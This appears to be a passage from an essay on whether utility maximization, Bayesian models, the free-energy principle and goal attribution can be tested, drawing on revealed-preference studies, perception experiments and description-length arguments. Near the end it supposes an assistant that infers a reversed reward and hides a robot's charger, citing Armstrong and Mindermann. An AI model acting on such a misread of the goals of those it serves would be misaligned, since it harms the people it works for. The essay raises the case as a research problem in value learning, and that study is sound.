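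A test can become easier to pass when shoppers have more goods to choose from. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that for a fixed number of purchases the area approaches 1 as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices keep varying but not too wildly. To fail our test, a shopper has to lean toward the fruit that costs more that day. A random shopper with two goods often does so. With a hundred goods, she usually spreads her money so thinly that she doesn't lean far enough in any direction to fail, much as a hundred coin flips rarely give 80 heads.

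Crawford and Tian simulated random shoppers facing prices that varied about as much as those in a record of grocery purchases by 2,100 Denver households. With ten purchases each, more than 90 percent passed once there were nine goods. With 50 purchases each, 95 percent passed at 20 goods. They also tried an existing procedure in which each new budget is just large enough to buy the previous basket. At ten goods, this weakened the test, and 97 percent of random shoppers passed instead of 77 percent.

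Further assumptions about tastes can make the test much stricter. With 24 goods and ten purchases, nearly every shopper who chooses at random passes. If we assume that the goods fall into six groups of four, and that a shopper's preferences within each group don't depend on what she buys from the others, at most 7 percent pass. If we also assume that the utilities from the six groups simply add up, only 0.5 percent do. So the objection that utility maximization excludes almost nothing in a supermarket may hold for the bare hypothesis but not for the versions economists often use.

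Expected utility theory is stricter than the hypothesis that Afriat's test examines, because it also restricts how people value gambles. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017) used the same laboratory data to compare the pass rates, power and predictive success of expected utility theory and rival theories of choice under risk.

### Households and laboratories

Beatty and Crawford (2010), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand*, applied Selten's measure to a large, nationally representative panel survey of Spanish consumers. They wrote that when purchases pass the test, it is hard to know whether this is a triumph for economic theory or a sign that "almost anything goes". They concluded that accounting for the test's leniency can radically change our view of how well the theory performs.

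Figures from *Statistical inference for measures of predictive success* (Demuynck 2015) show how large the effect can be. The paper uses purchases of 14 kinds of goods by 671 Spanish households over eight quarters. All the households bought tobacco every quarter, so they aren't typical. The results imply that about 92 percent of them passed Afriat's test, but so did about 91 percent of random shoppers with the same prices and budgets. The predictive success was 0.012, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.008 to 0.033, so we can't tell whether the theory did better than chance.

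The households may all have been maximizing utility rather than choosing at random, in which case eight quarters of shopping were too few to show it. Experimenters can tell the two apart much more easily because they choose the budgets themselves. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) examines whether people who face several decisions at once make each one separately or consider them together. Random choices would pass its strictest test about once in ten million tries. Some of the individual comparisons are weak, and random choices pass one of them 43 percent of the time, but they rarely pass all of them.

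In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues report a large field experiment that scored how consistent each person's choices were with maximizing utility. According to Crawford and Tian, the design used 25 budgets. The scores varied widely. People with higher incomes and more education were more consistent, as were men and younger people. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 percent more wealth.

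The link with wealth matters because the experimenters didn't choose the scoring method to fit people's savings. If utility maximization were only a way of redescribing choices, we would have no reason to expect the scores to be related to anything else. We can't infer the cause from the correlation alone, though. People who choose inconsistently may lose money, as the money-pump argument suggests, or some people may pay more attention both to experiments and to their finances.

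### After a violation

If a person's choices contain a cycle, they refute the hypothesis that she maximizes a stable, increasing utility function over the listed goods. Dean (2015), in the lecture notes *Testing for Rationality*, argues that it would be too strong to stop at that verdict. Real data almost always violate GARP, he says, since one mistaken choice is enough, and calling everybody irrational isn't an interesting result. The Spanish households are a counterexample to "almost always", but his point applies to demanding tests, where even careful people will make mistakes.

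So researchers often allow for error, for example by accepting anyone whose efficiency index is above some threshold. This also makes the test easier for random shoppers. If we accept an index of 0.8 in the example with apples and pears, our inconsistent shopper passes, and the proportion of random shoppers who fail drops from one in nine to one in 25. If we lowered the threshold until everybody passed, the hypothesis would again exclude nothing. A more powerful test can allow some error and still reject nearly all random choices. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, allowing two errors raises the chance that random choices pass the strictest test from about one in ten million to eight in a million.

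Another response keeps maximization but changes what people maximize. Crawford and De Rock survey models in which people value the characteristics of goods instead of the goods themselves, form habits, or belong to households whose members want different things. Our shopper's purchases make sense if she and her husband share the €10, she likes apples, he likes pears, and they take turns choosing. This could well be true, and we could look for evidence by asking who went shopping on Monday or by testing people who live alone. But if we assume a husband only because the purchases contain a cycle, we learn nothing new about the shopper.

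Demuynck's other results show that such changes can be worth making. He first tested a strict model in which a household plans its spending over time and adds up the utility from each quarter. Within Afriat's method, this means that the λs can't vary freely from one quarter to the next. His figures imply that one household out of 671 passed. He then let past smoking affect how much people value things now, in two different ways:

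| Model | Households that pass | Random shoppers that pass | Predictive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning over time, no habits | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.001 |
| Last quarter's smoking matters | 26% | 23% | 0.03 |
| Smoking builds up a habit that gradually wears off | 53% | 38% | 0.15 |

Each change made the model easier for random shoppers to satisfy, but in the last model the pass rate for real households rose by considerably more. The gradual-habits model fails for 47 percent of households, compared with 8 percent for simple utility maximization, yet the gradual-habits model has about twelve times the predictive success. Basing the habit on tobacco purchases recorded in the survey helps. If the theorist could set the strength of each household's habit separately for each quarter, without records to constrain it, the habit would work like the unrecorded cigarettes in Varian's result, and every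 household would pass.

Predictive success adjusts for a model's flexibility, because random shoppers benefit from the same flexibility, but it doesn't adjust for choosing between models after seeing the data. If an economist tries ten theories of habit on the Spanish households and reports only the best one, its score will be too high. A fair comparison would also try all ten on the random shoppers.

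## What makes a Bayesian or free-energy account testable?

Economists made utility maximization testable by fixing the list of goods in advance and asking how often a shopper choosing at random would pass the test. Psychologists who model perception and judgment as Bayesian have more to fix, including a prior, a payoff for each right or wrong answer, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of each observation in each state of the world. Unlike a customer's purchases, what a person expects to see doesn't appear in any record.

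In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Bowers and Davis accuse modelers of adjusting all of these after seeing the results. Goalkeepers facing a penalty save more shots if they wait to see where the ball goes, but nearly all of them dive early. The researchers who reported this called it optimal, on the assumption that a keeper feels worse about a goal if he stood still. Bowers and Davis find that reasonable, but point out that waiting would also have counted as optimal if the model had rewarded only saves. They also repeat a point from Jones and Love's *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), that Bayesian modelers rarely compare their model with other Bayesian models that make different assumptions.

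Griffiths and colleagues also deny that Bayesian models have more freedom than their rivals. Neural network models of reading usually build in the logarithm of each word's frequency because it fits the data. A Bayesian model by Dennis Norris, one of Griffiths's co-authors, instead derives the effect of frequency from the prior probability of meeting the word. But Norris also allowed the prior to reflect other things, such as the age at which people learn a word, and he and his colleagues changed the model's likelihood more than once when the model failed to predict an experimental result. In *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) reply that they never claimed Bayesian models were more flexible than others, only that they were no less flexible, contrary to what proponents often claim. They add that a good fit is weak evidence for a particular prior if a different prior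 and likelihood would have fitted equally well.

### Do people expect things to move slowly?

Moving objects look slower when contrast is low, which may be why drivers speed up in fog. In 2002 Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson explained the illusion by supposing that people expect things to move slowly, and rely more on this expectation when they can't see well.

Suppose the prior over speed is a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 10 degrees of visual angle per second, and a striped pattern drifts past at 10 degrees per second. If the pattern is clear, the error in the eye's measurement might have a standard deviation of 2. The best estimate is then, on average, 10 × 100/(100 + 4) = 9.6. If the pattern is faint and the standard deviation of the error is 5, the best estimate falls to 10 × 100/(100 + 25) = 8.

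Weiss and his colleagues admitted that they had "no direct evidence" for the prior. They also added a function relating actual to perceived contrast and, according to Bowers and Davis, justified it only by the better fit. Because the prior was chosen to explain the illusion, the illusion is little evidence that people have this prior.

But the model does rule out some results, since with a prior like this one, making a pattern fainter can only make it look slower. In 2006 Peter Thompson and his colleagues found that at higher speeds, faint patterns often look faster than they are. This supports Griffiths and colleagues, since a specific model's prediction failed. However, Alan Stocker and Simoncelli wrote in the same year that if their own data had shown such an effect, their Bayesian model could have fitted it with a prior that rises at high speeds. They didn't do this, but a prior chosen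 for that reason would be exactly what Bowers and Davis are complaining about.

Both sides seem partly right. The slow-speed model was falsifiable, and its simplest version is probably false. The claim that motion perception is optimal under some prior survived because nobody had said which priors were allowed. Under a prior that rises at high speeds, people expect very fast motion to be more common than moderately fast motion. If their expectations come from experience, researchers could check this by recording the motion people's eyes encounter in a day.

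### Measuring the prior in the world

In a few studies, modelers do get the prior from records. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked students to predict eight kinds of quantity. One question gave a man's age (18, 39, 61, 83 or 96, depending on the group) and asked how long he would live. Griffiths and Tenenbaum took the prior from actual life spans, so they couldn't adjust it to fit the students' answers.

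We can work out such a prediction for a simpler population in which people die at 60, 75 or 90, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Suppose we meet a man of 18 at a random moment in his life. The chance of meeting him at that age is inversely proportional to his life span, so we divide each probability by the corresponding life span and rescale the results to sum to 1, which gives 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The median, which is our prediction, is 75. If he is 61, he can't die at 60, but the median is still 75. If he is 83, he can only die at 90, so the median is 90.

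The students' predictions often matched the optimal ones, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded that people have accurate priors and use them. But Michael Mozer and his colleagues fitted the same data equally well with a model in which each person relies on just two remembered cases. Bowers and Davis suggest that the students may simply have known that people live to about 75, and added a few years for men who were already older. In the example above, this rule gives nearly the same answers as Bayes' rule.

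The rule would do worse for quantities without a typical value. If the probability of a film's total takings is inversely proportional to the square of the amount, the best prediction is about 1.4 times whatever the film has taken so far, whether that is one million or a hundred million. Testing quantities with differently shaped distributions helps to distinguish the explanations. Stephan Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Michael Kalish later ran experiments in which the Bayesian model did better than the two-memory model. Bowers and Davis object that the two-memory model is a straw man, because Mozer and his colleagues built it to show that the original conclusion was too strong, not as a serious theory of how people make predictions.

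### Using the same prior twice

If a person actually has a given prior, it should affect their behavior in more than one task. Researchers can test this by estimating the prior in one task and using it, without further adjustment, to predict behavior in another.

A gray disc that is brighter at the top usually looks like a bump, and one that is brighter at the bottom looks like a dent, because people assume that light comes from above. Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004), in *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior*, gave people active experience that conflicted with this assumption. Their assumed light direction changed, and the change carried over to a different task. The carryover is good evidence for the prior because people who had only learned new answers to the training questions would have had no reason to answer differently in the other task. Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010),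 in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, used several hours of feedback to push people away from the assumption.

Priors do not always transfer between tasks. *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior* describes an experiment that trained people by sight and touch in surroundings that contradicted their priors. Afterwards, they judged shapes as if the light came from a different direction, but the experimenters found no such change in how they searched for an odd shape among many. Either the training was too weak to affect visual search, or the visual system doesn't use a single light prior for everything. A modeler could allow a separate prior for each task, but then measuring one would not help us predict the others.

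Something similar has happened in the study of reasoning. In a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards marked A, K, 2 and 7, and choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 2 on the other. They should turn over the 7, since an A on its back would break the rule, but many turn over the 2, which can't break it. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater showed that turning over the 2 is sensible if people want to learn whether As and 2s go together and assume that both are rare, because an A behind the 2 would then be unlikely unless the two were connected.

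A meta-analysis of 65 experiments then examined a related task in which people judge whether a conclusion follows from a rule of this kind. To fit those results, the model had to assume that As and 2s were common. Oaksford and Chater answered that people treat the rule as an assertion in one task and as a conjecture in the other, so they may reasonably make different assumptions. This might be true, but the original prior failed to carry over, and the explanation is a new hypothesis. An experimenter could test it by presenting the same rule as a guess to some people and as a fact to others.

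### Changing the prior or the payoff

Experimenters can also teach people a prior. In 2004 Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert had people reach for a target while seeing a cursor instead of their hand. They shifted the cursor sideways by an amount that varied from trial to trial, with a mean of 1 centimeter and a standard deviation of 0.5 centimeters. Halfway through the movement, people briefly saw the cursor, sometimes sharply and sometimes blurred.

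Suppose the cursor appears to have shifted by 2 centimeters. If the blur adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 centimeters, the glimpse and the prior are equally reliable, and the best estimate of the shift is 1.5 centimeters. If the standard deviation is 1 centimeter, the best estimate is 1.2. If people don't see the cursor at all, the best estimate is the average shift, 1 centimeter. Körding and Wolpert found that people did rely more on the average shift when the glimpse was less clear. Someone who had learned only the average, and ignored the glimpse's reliability, would have corrected by the same amount however clear the glimpse was.

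We can test the goalkeepers' payoffs in the same way. If they dive early because standing still looks bad, they should wait more often in a practice session nobody watches, or when their club pays them for each save and makes clear that it doesn't care how they look. If neither change made a difference, we would have some reason to think diving early is just a mistake or a habit.

### Separating the parts of a model

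When several models fit, researchers can compare them while penalizing flexibility. Suppose one model predicts that a person will choose the left-hand option on 80 percent of trials, and another treats every percentage as equally likely beforehand. If the person chooses left on 16 of 20 trials, the probability of this result is 0.22 under the first model and 1/21, or 0.05, under the flexible one, so the result favors the first model by more than four to one. If the person chooses left on 10 trials, the result favors the flexible model by 23 to one. This method is similar to Selten's correction for theories that allow too much, but it uses probabilities instead of a list of permitted outcomes. Griffiths and colleagues cite a 2011 study of visual search that compared Bayesian models with seven non-Bayesian ones, and say that such comparisons are common, whereas Bowers and Davis say that they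 are rare and that the rivals are often weak.

Comparison can't help if two models make the same predictions in every condition of the experiment. Take speed perception again, and assume that the eye's errors follow a bell curve with the same spread at every speed. When the errors are small, the average bias in a Bayesian estimate is roughly

bias ≈ σ² × s,

where σ² is the variance of the errors and s is the slope of the logarithm of the prior at the true speed. In the earlier example, σ² was 4 and s was −0.1, which gives a bias of −0.4 and an estimate of 9.6.

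If we test people at only one level of contrast, we can divide whatever biases we find by σ² and build a prior with the resulting slopes, so almost any set of biases fits some prior. A second level of contrast makes the model testable. If the slope at one speed is −0.1, the bias at that speed has to be −0.8 at a contrast where σ² is 8. If we find a positive bias instead, no prior can fit both results. This test requires knowing σ², which we can estimate from how often people confuse two similar speeds.

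A second contrast level also helps distinguish priors from payoffs. Suppose people have no expectations about speed but want to avoid overestimates, so they lower their answers by a fixed number of standard deviations. Doubling the variance then multiplies the bias by only 1.41, giving −0.57 instead of the −0.8 expected under the prior account.

In 2014 Luigi Acerbi, Wei Ji Ma and Sethu Vijayakumar developed a general method for checking which parts of a Bayesian model an experiment can identify. For a task in which people estimate time intervals, they showed that some designs separate the parts better than others. For speed perception with a slow-speed prior, they found that the reconstruction of the prior was fairly robust. This answers the worry that we could never learn people's prior from such experiments, though it doesn't show that the prior is correct.

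The assumption of equal errors at every speed matters, though. In 2024 Michael Hahn and Xue-Xin Wei showed that biases in Bayesian estimates have several sources, including a pull toward what people expect and a push away from values that the senses register most precisely. If people register slow speeds more precisely than fast ones, this push could make fast patterns look faster without a prior that rises at high speeds. This would be a better Bayesian reply to Thompson's results than inventing a new prior, because experimenters can measure how precisely people register each speed.

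### What the free-energy principle assumes

All these remedies apply to a free-energy model of a particular task, since it also contains a prior and a likelihood, but not to the free-energy principle itself, which isn't about any particular task. The principle assumes that a physical system meets certain conditions, though, and we can ask which systems meet them.

In the standard formulation, the system changes according to its current state plus random noise that is independent from moment to moment. It has a steady state, meaning that the probability of finding it in each condition doesn't change over time. It also has a statistical boundary, called a Markov blanket, between inside and outside. Once we know the state of the boundary, we can't learn anything more about the inside by observing the outside.

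An animal seems to have a boundary like this, because the world affects its brain only through its senses. But having no direct connection isn't enough. Let L be the brightness of a lamp, E the activity in a rat's eye and B the activity in its brain, each measured from its average level. Suppose they change as follows, where the W terms are independent random noise:

dL = −L dt + √2 dW₁
dE = (L − E) dt + √2 dW₂
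dB = (E − B) dt + √2 dW₃

The lamp (L) affects the brain (B) only through the eye (E). In the steady state, the covariance of L and E is 0.5, that of E and B is 0.875, and the variance of E is 1.5. If the eye were a Markov blanket, the covariance of L and B would have to be 0.5 × 0.875/1.5 = 0.29, but it is 0.25, because the brain's activity partly reflects the eye's activity a moment ago. If the brain is very active while the eye is only moderately active, the eye's activity has probably been falling, so the lamp is probably dimmer than you would guess from the eye alone.

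The condition would hold exactly if the eye and the lamp affected each other equally, the brain and the eye did too, and all the connections were weak enough for the system to settle down. But eyes don't usually affect lamps as strongly as lamps affect eyes. In 2021 Miguel Aguilera and colleagues reported a more general version of this problem. They found that the principle's conditions hold for only a very narrow range of simple linear systems with weak connections, and that these systems needed a symmetry between perception and action that is highly unusual in living things.

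Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai gave counterexamples to a central mathematical claim in an early formulation of the free-energy principle, and showed that researchers had used definitions of a Markov blanket that aren't equivalent. Friston and two colleagues replied that the criticisms concerned an early version, and discussed how the argument works for systems whose parts are sparsely connected.

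A defender could also say that 0.25 is close to 0.29, and that physicists treat planets as points without objection. Friston makes a similar comparison in *The Physics of 'As If'*. He says astronomers can describe the moon's motion exactly by treating it as a sphere, although anyone landing there needs to know about the craters. Similarly, he says, we can describe the activity of large groups of neurons exactly as inference, at a suitable scale. Michael Kirchhoff, whose book Friston was discussing, agrees about the scale but replies in *Response to Karl Friston* that the exactness depends on idealized conditions. He compares the principle to Galileo's law that, without friction, a ball rolling into a U-shaped hollow will climb to the height it started from.

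Kirchhoff means the comparison as a compliment, but it also suggests a test. We trust the law because we can measure friction and see the ball fall short by about the expected amount. For the rat, someone would have to show that a small departure from the conditions produces only a small departure from inference, which isn't obviously true.

### Broad or informative

Colombo and Wright (2018), in *First principles in the life sciences*, show that the scope of the free-energy principle changes between formulations. Some are about brains, others about any living thing, including plants and single cells, and others about any complex adaptive system, including social networks. They reconstruct the argument for the principle in six steps. Roughly, the argument is that an adaptive system keeps its important variables within limits, which means limiting the average surprise of its sensory states.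 Minimizing free energy limits that surprise, so a system that minimizes free energy will keep itself intact.

Friston draws a stronger conclusion, which they quote: "systems that do not minimize free energy cannot exist". The argument as reconstructed doesn't establish this, because it shows only that minimizing free energy is one way to survive. Friston and Klaas Stephan illustrate the idea with an imaginary snowflake that has wings and flies to wherever it is cold enough. But an ordinary snowflake in a freezer also survives without doing anything.

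Defenders can respond that the snowflake in the freezer also minimizes free energy, because we can describe it that way. The principle then covers everything that persists, but we can't learn from it what a particular thing is like, such as whether it has wings. Or they can insist on the mathematical conditions. The principle then has definite implications for systems that meet those conditions, but someone has to show that brains do. It is hard to have both broad scope and definite content. Gomez-Marin, in *Making life & mind as clear as possible, but not clearer*, makes this point with the example of a loose blanket, which covers nearly anybody but fits nobody properly.

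Like Williams, he accuses free-energy theorists of turning a description of brains into a claim about how they work. Baggs and Raja (2022) argue that even if we accept the boundaries that theorists draw around organisms, those boundaries don't achieve what proponents want. In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) argue that it is a fallacy to accuse the principle of confusing a map with the territory. They may be right that a careful user of the principle doesn't make this mistake.

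### Theories that can fail

Predictive coding, unlike the free-energy principle itself, is a theory about neurons. It holds that higher levels of the brain send predictions to lower levels, and lower levels send back the errors. The brain weights each error by its precision, meaning how reliable it takes the signal to be. Friston says predictive coding follows from the principle if we add three approximations. So if experiments showed predictive coding was wrong, he could give up one of the approximations and keep the principle.

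Researchers have looked for signs of predictive coding in the brain, with mixed results. In *Predict this*, Samara (2026) cites a 2025 study that found only limited evidence that telling people which striped pattern was likely to appear changed their brain's electrical response to it. She also describes two more successful brain-imaging experiments on hearing, in which people could expect a sound either because it had been repeated or because the experimenters had told them the rule. The experimenters compared three hypotheses about which of these expectations matter, and responses along the auditory pathway fitted the hypothesis that both do.

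Samara worries that researchers can explain away failed predictions by adjusting "precision". Suppose an anxious person believes their heart is beating 94 times a minute when it is beating 70 times. They may be too confident in a prior of 100. If the prior has a precision of 4 and the signal from the heart has a precision of 1, the estimate is (4 × 100 + 1 × 70)/5 = 94. Or they may have ordinary confidence in that prior but barely register the signal. With precisions of 1 and 0.25, the estimate is (1 × 100 + 0.25 × 70)/1.25, which is also 94. A researcher who finds that anxious people overestimate their heart rate can use either explanation to claim support for predictive processing, the wider family of theories to which predictive coding belongs.

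Now suppose each person hears their heartbeat through a speaker, which adds an independent signal with a precision of 1. The overconfident person's estimate falls to 90 and the other person's falls to 83. Samara wants researchers to state this kind of prediction in advance. She proposes that they specify what the brain is predicting and over what period, how they will measure error, which kind of uncertainty matters, how the brain reduces the error, and at least one result that would favor a rival explanation. She considers the last item the most important. Her checklist is for studies that describe their theory only in words, and she considers quantitative comparison of explicit models better still.

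Hohwy's proposal to check whether the brain's descending signals carry information about precision would meet this standard. He says a negative result would count specifically against the principle, because broader theories of prediction in the brain don't require such signals. But if Friston is right that predictive coding needs extra approximations, it is unclear why the finding would refute the principle rather than one of those approximations. Hohwy's other falsifier, a creature that persists without acting, doesn't help if we can redescribe the creature, as with the snowflake. Defenders would have to agree beforehand on what result would make them give up the principle, and they don't seem to have done so.

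*The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory*, a 2025 preprint attacking the principle, goes further and calls for its "immediate retirement as a scientific framework". It argues that the principle offers no mechanisms and has produced no new, testable prediction that wasn't fitted afterwards. The principle itself offers no mechanisms, as Friston's own account implies, but predictive coding is a mechanism, and the mixed results show that experiments can go against it. A single successful prediction that rival theories didn't make would refute the charge about predictions.

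*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* accepts that some of the objections in Steven Byrnes's *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* are valid, but not that they are strong enough to justify abandoning the principle. Byrnes likes the idea that the cortex predicts its inputs and learns from its errors, but he says that people who have nothing to do with the free-energy principle widely accept this idea. If he is right, evidence for prediction in the cortex gives us little reason to believe in the principle, since those people expected the same thing without it.

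## Does preferring simpler models settle which goals and beliefs a system has?

Psychologists can sometimes measure a person's priors outside the experiment, but often the only evidence about a system's goals or beliefs is its behavior. Even then, preferring simpler models might answer all three charges of emptiness by ruling out models that only restate the behavior and keeping the informative ones. The utility function that makes the twitching robot optimal, for example, restates the robot's policy without explaining the twitching. The same is true of preferences defined by whatever usually happens to a rat, or a separate advantage invented for each trait of a wasp.

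### Dennett's lectern

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. We can use physics, as a cook does to predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner. We can assume that the thing will work as designed, as we do when we expect an alarm clock to ring at its set time without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Or we can take the intentional stance and predict that the thing will act on the beliefs and desires it ought to have. Dennett holds that anything whose behavior is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from this stance really is a believer.

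This seems to count too many things as having beliefs and desires. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, which is what the lectern does. Dennett answers that we could already predict this without mentioning beliefs or desires, so the intentional stance gains us nothing.

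Attributing beliefs and desires to people lets us predict a lot from little information. Dennett imagines a Martian who can predict everything from physics, and a human who merely overhears that someone is driving home for dinner. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour, and is right whichever streets the driver takes. This looks miraculous to the Martian. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces a passage in which Dennett says that we talk about beliefs and desires to describe patterns in human affairs that persist despite physical disturbances.

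Dennett also applies the intentional stance to thermostats, and he quotes an electrician who told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett thinks this goes too far. He would allow talk of goals only where it unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common. For example, saying that an animal "will go after that rabbit somehow" covers running, digging and waiting by a hole, which are very different movements. A thermostat does not meet this condition because it does much the same thing every time the room gets cold.

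### The principle of prime action

We can apply the same test to general principles. Friston and his co-authors compare their principle to the principle of least action. To use least action, physicists choose a formula called a Lagrangian, add up its value along a path to get a number called the action, and (roughly speaking) predict the path with the smallest action. Presumably every law of motion would fit some Lagrangian, so the principle alone isn't falsifiable either.

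One commentator on the free-energy principle asks why we should prefer least action to a made-up "principle of prime action", according to which the action is always a prime number. Suppose a 1-kilogram ball rolls freely at 3 meters per second for 2 seconds. The usual Lagrangian is its kinetic energy, 4.5 joules, so the action is 9, which isn't prime. If we add 1 to the Lagrangian, the action becomes 11, and the principle holds. For a ball rolling at 4 meters per second, the action is 16, and the same correction gives 18, so we need a different one, such as ½, which gives 17. The corrections also change if we measure in different units. Least action needs one formula for both balls, which implies that neither will swerve.

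The commentator suspects, without having done the mathematics, that prime action would generally need much clumsier formulas. We could measure that clumsiness with the Solomonoff prior, which halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in the shortest computer program that states it. A principle with an extremely low weight would be effectively falsified if we had any other explanation. We could in theory score the free-energy principle this way too, but no general method can find the shortest program, so we would be comparing the shortest ones anyone had thought of.

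### Counting bits

Suppose the robot moves around a floor of 100 squares, one square at a time, in any of four directions. Each time it reaches its charger, someone carries it to a new starting square. We record 1,000 moves. Each move takes 2 bits to list, so the full list takes 2,000 bits.

Alternatively, we can describe the robot as taking the shortest route to its charger. Suppose the instructions for finding shortest routes take 300 bits, a map of the blocked squares takes 100, and the charger's position takes 7. The robot departs from the shortest route on 50 of its moves, and recording these exceptions takes about 366 bits. The total is about 773 bits, so describing the goal, the world and the exceptions takes far fewer bits than listing the behavior.

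A list isn't the shortest alternative, though. We could draw an arrow on each square to show which way the robot usually goes from there. The arrows take 200 bits, and the same exceptions bring the total to 566. This is shorter than the description with the goal, so we don't yet have a reason to say that the robot wants to reach its charger. But if the charger moves, we need new arrows, whereas the description with the goal needs only a new position.

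| Description of 1,000 moves | Charger in one place | Charger in three places | Charger in ten places |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of moves | 2,000 bits | 2,000 bits | 2,000 bits |
| Arrows on the squares | 566 bits | 966 bits | 2,366 bits |
| Goal and map | 773 bits | 787 bits | 836 bits |

This gives Bennett's condition a number. The goal saves bits when it accounts for many sets of movements that would otherwise need separate descriptions.

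For the robot that only twitches, the rule "always twitch" might take 20 bits to describe. A description in which the robot scores twitching 1 and everything else 0, then picks the highest-scoring action, might take 50. The copied goal takes more bits because it contains the rule it copies, so a preference for simpler models favors the rule, as the reply to the critics predicts. But the difference is only 30 bits, and it stays the same however long we watch.

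### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make a comparison like this one using Bayes' rule. They treat "agent" and "device" as rival hypotheses and give each a prior probability of one half. A device is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it, but sometimes makes a mistake. Physics describes a thrown stone better than a goal does, because wanting to reach the ground wouldn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, only reacts to the current position, but describing its reactions takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is a short description.

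Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a small maze containing four colored balloons. A device could respond only to what was directly in front of it and to its own last move, which still allowed more than 100 trillion rules. An agent could have any of four goals, one for each balloon. The experimenters chose the triangle's path, and the method calculated how improbable the path was under each hypothesis. In the table, each additional point means the path was about 2.7 times less probable.

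| What the triangle did | Improbability if a device | Improbability if an agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
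| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

These verdicts are sensible. The triangle that took nearly twice as long as necessary still counts as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach, and a simple reactive rule would probably not have reached it. The triangle that changed its mind counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed for changes of goal in that test. Without that allowance, the figure for the agent would have been 92.1, and the test would have favored the device. To keep the allowance from explaining every path, they gave a change of goal a low probability, which falls as the path gets longer, so a triangle that changed goals at every step would have been very improbable as an agent.

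The last row is less convincing. The method gives the random triangle a 92 percent chance of being a device, but assuming that each of the four directions is equally likely at every step gives a figure of 138.6, which is better than the figure for either hypothesis. The method compares only an agent and a device, and neither describes the triangle well.

The other verdicts also depend on what Orseau and colleagues put on the two lists. They allowed only balloons as goals and used the true map of the maze in the calculation. McGregor and colleagues describe their theorem about deterministic policies as a challenge for this approach. Orseau and colleagues avoid that challenge here by leaving out contrived goals and environments.

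They also discuss what happens if we allow every possible program. A device's program can then contain a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device takes only a fixed number of extra bits, and no amount of evidence can favor the agent description by more than that. They suggest penalizing programs that take a long time to run, which would count against a device that imitates a planner. But if agents aren't penalized for their own planning, everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for the length of an agent's goal. This may be reasonable, but the answer then depends on how heavily we decide to penalize planning.

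### Rational, anti-rational and indifferent

Suppose we agree that a system has a goal and want to know which one. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides the explanation of behavior into a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each state, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. A person's planner includes all their biases and mistakes. The paper assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment works, so observing more behavior can't help.

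The robot may value its charger and have a planner that picks the best route to it. It may hate its charger and have a planner that always picks the worst action by the robot's own values, which also takes it straight to the charger. Or it may value nothing and have a planner that ignores rewards and produces these movements regardless. All three pairs of values and planner give the same behavior wherever we put the charger. Going from the rational pair to the reversed one means changing a plus to a minus and "best" to "worst". If that adds 2 bits, the totals for one charger position are 773 bits for the rational pair and 775 for the reversed one.

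Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a similar result holds in general, provided that a few basic operations are short to write. Given the simplest planner and reward function that together produce a policy, a short program can run them to get that policy and then build a planner that ignores rewards and always follows it. The indifferent pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair. The same argument works for a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the policy does, combined with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. It also works if the reward is −1 instead and the planner takes the lowest immediate reward.

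Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that at least for people, the explanation we would regard as reasonable is longer than these, because it would have to specify the size of each bias. For instance, experimenters have shown that the last digits of people's social security numbers can influence how much they will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

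This matters if we want to help the robot, but not if we only want to predict it. An assistant that accepted the reversed explanation would hide the charger. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that if nothing limits the possible reward functions, then whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the worst possible loss.

It can also be unclear whether someone has changed a person's behavior by informing or manipulating her. Suppose a woman buys a product after seeing an advertisement. Perhaps she is rational and wants the product once she knows about it. Or perhaps her wishes haven't changed and the advertisement has made her act against them. Both explanations fit everything she does.

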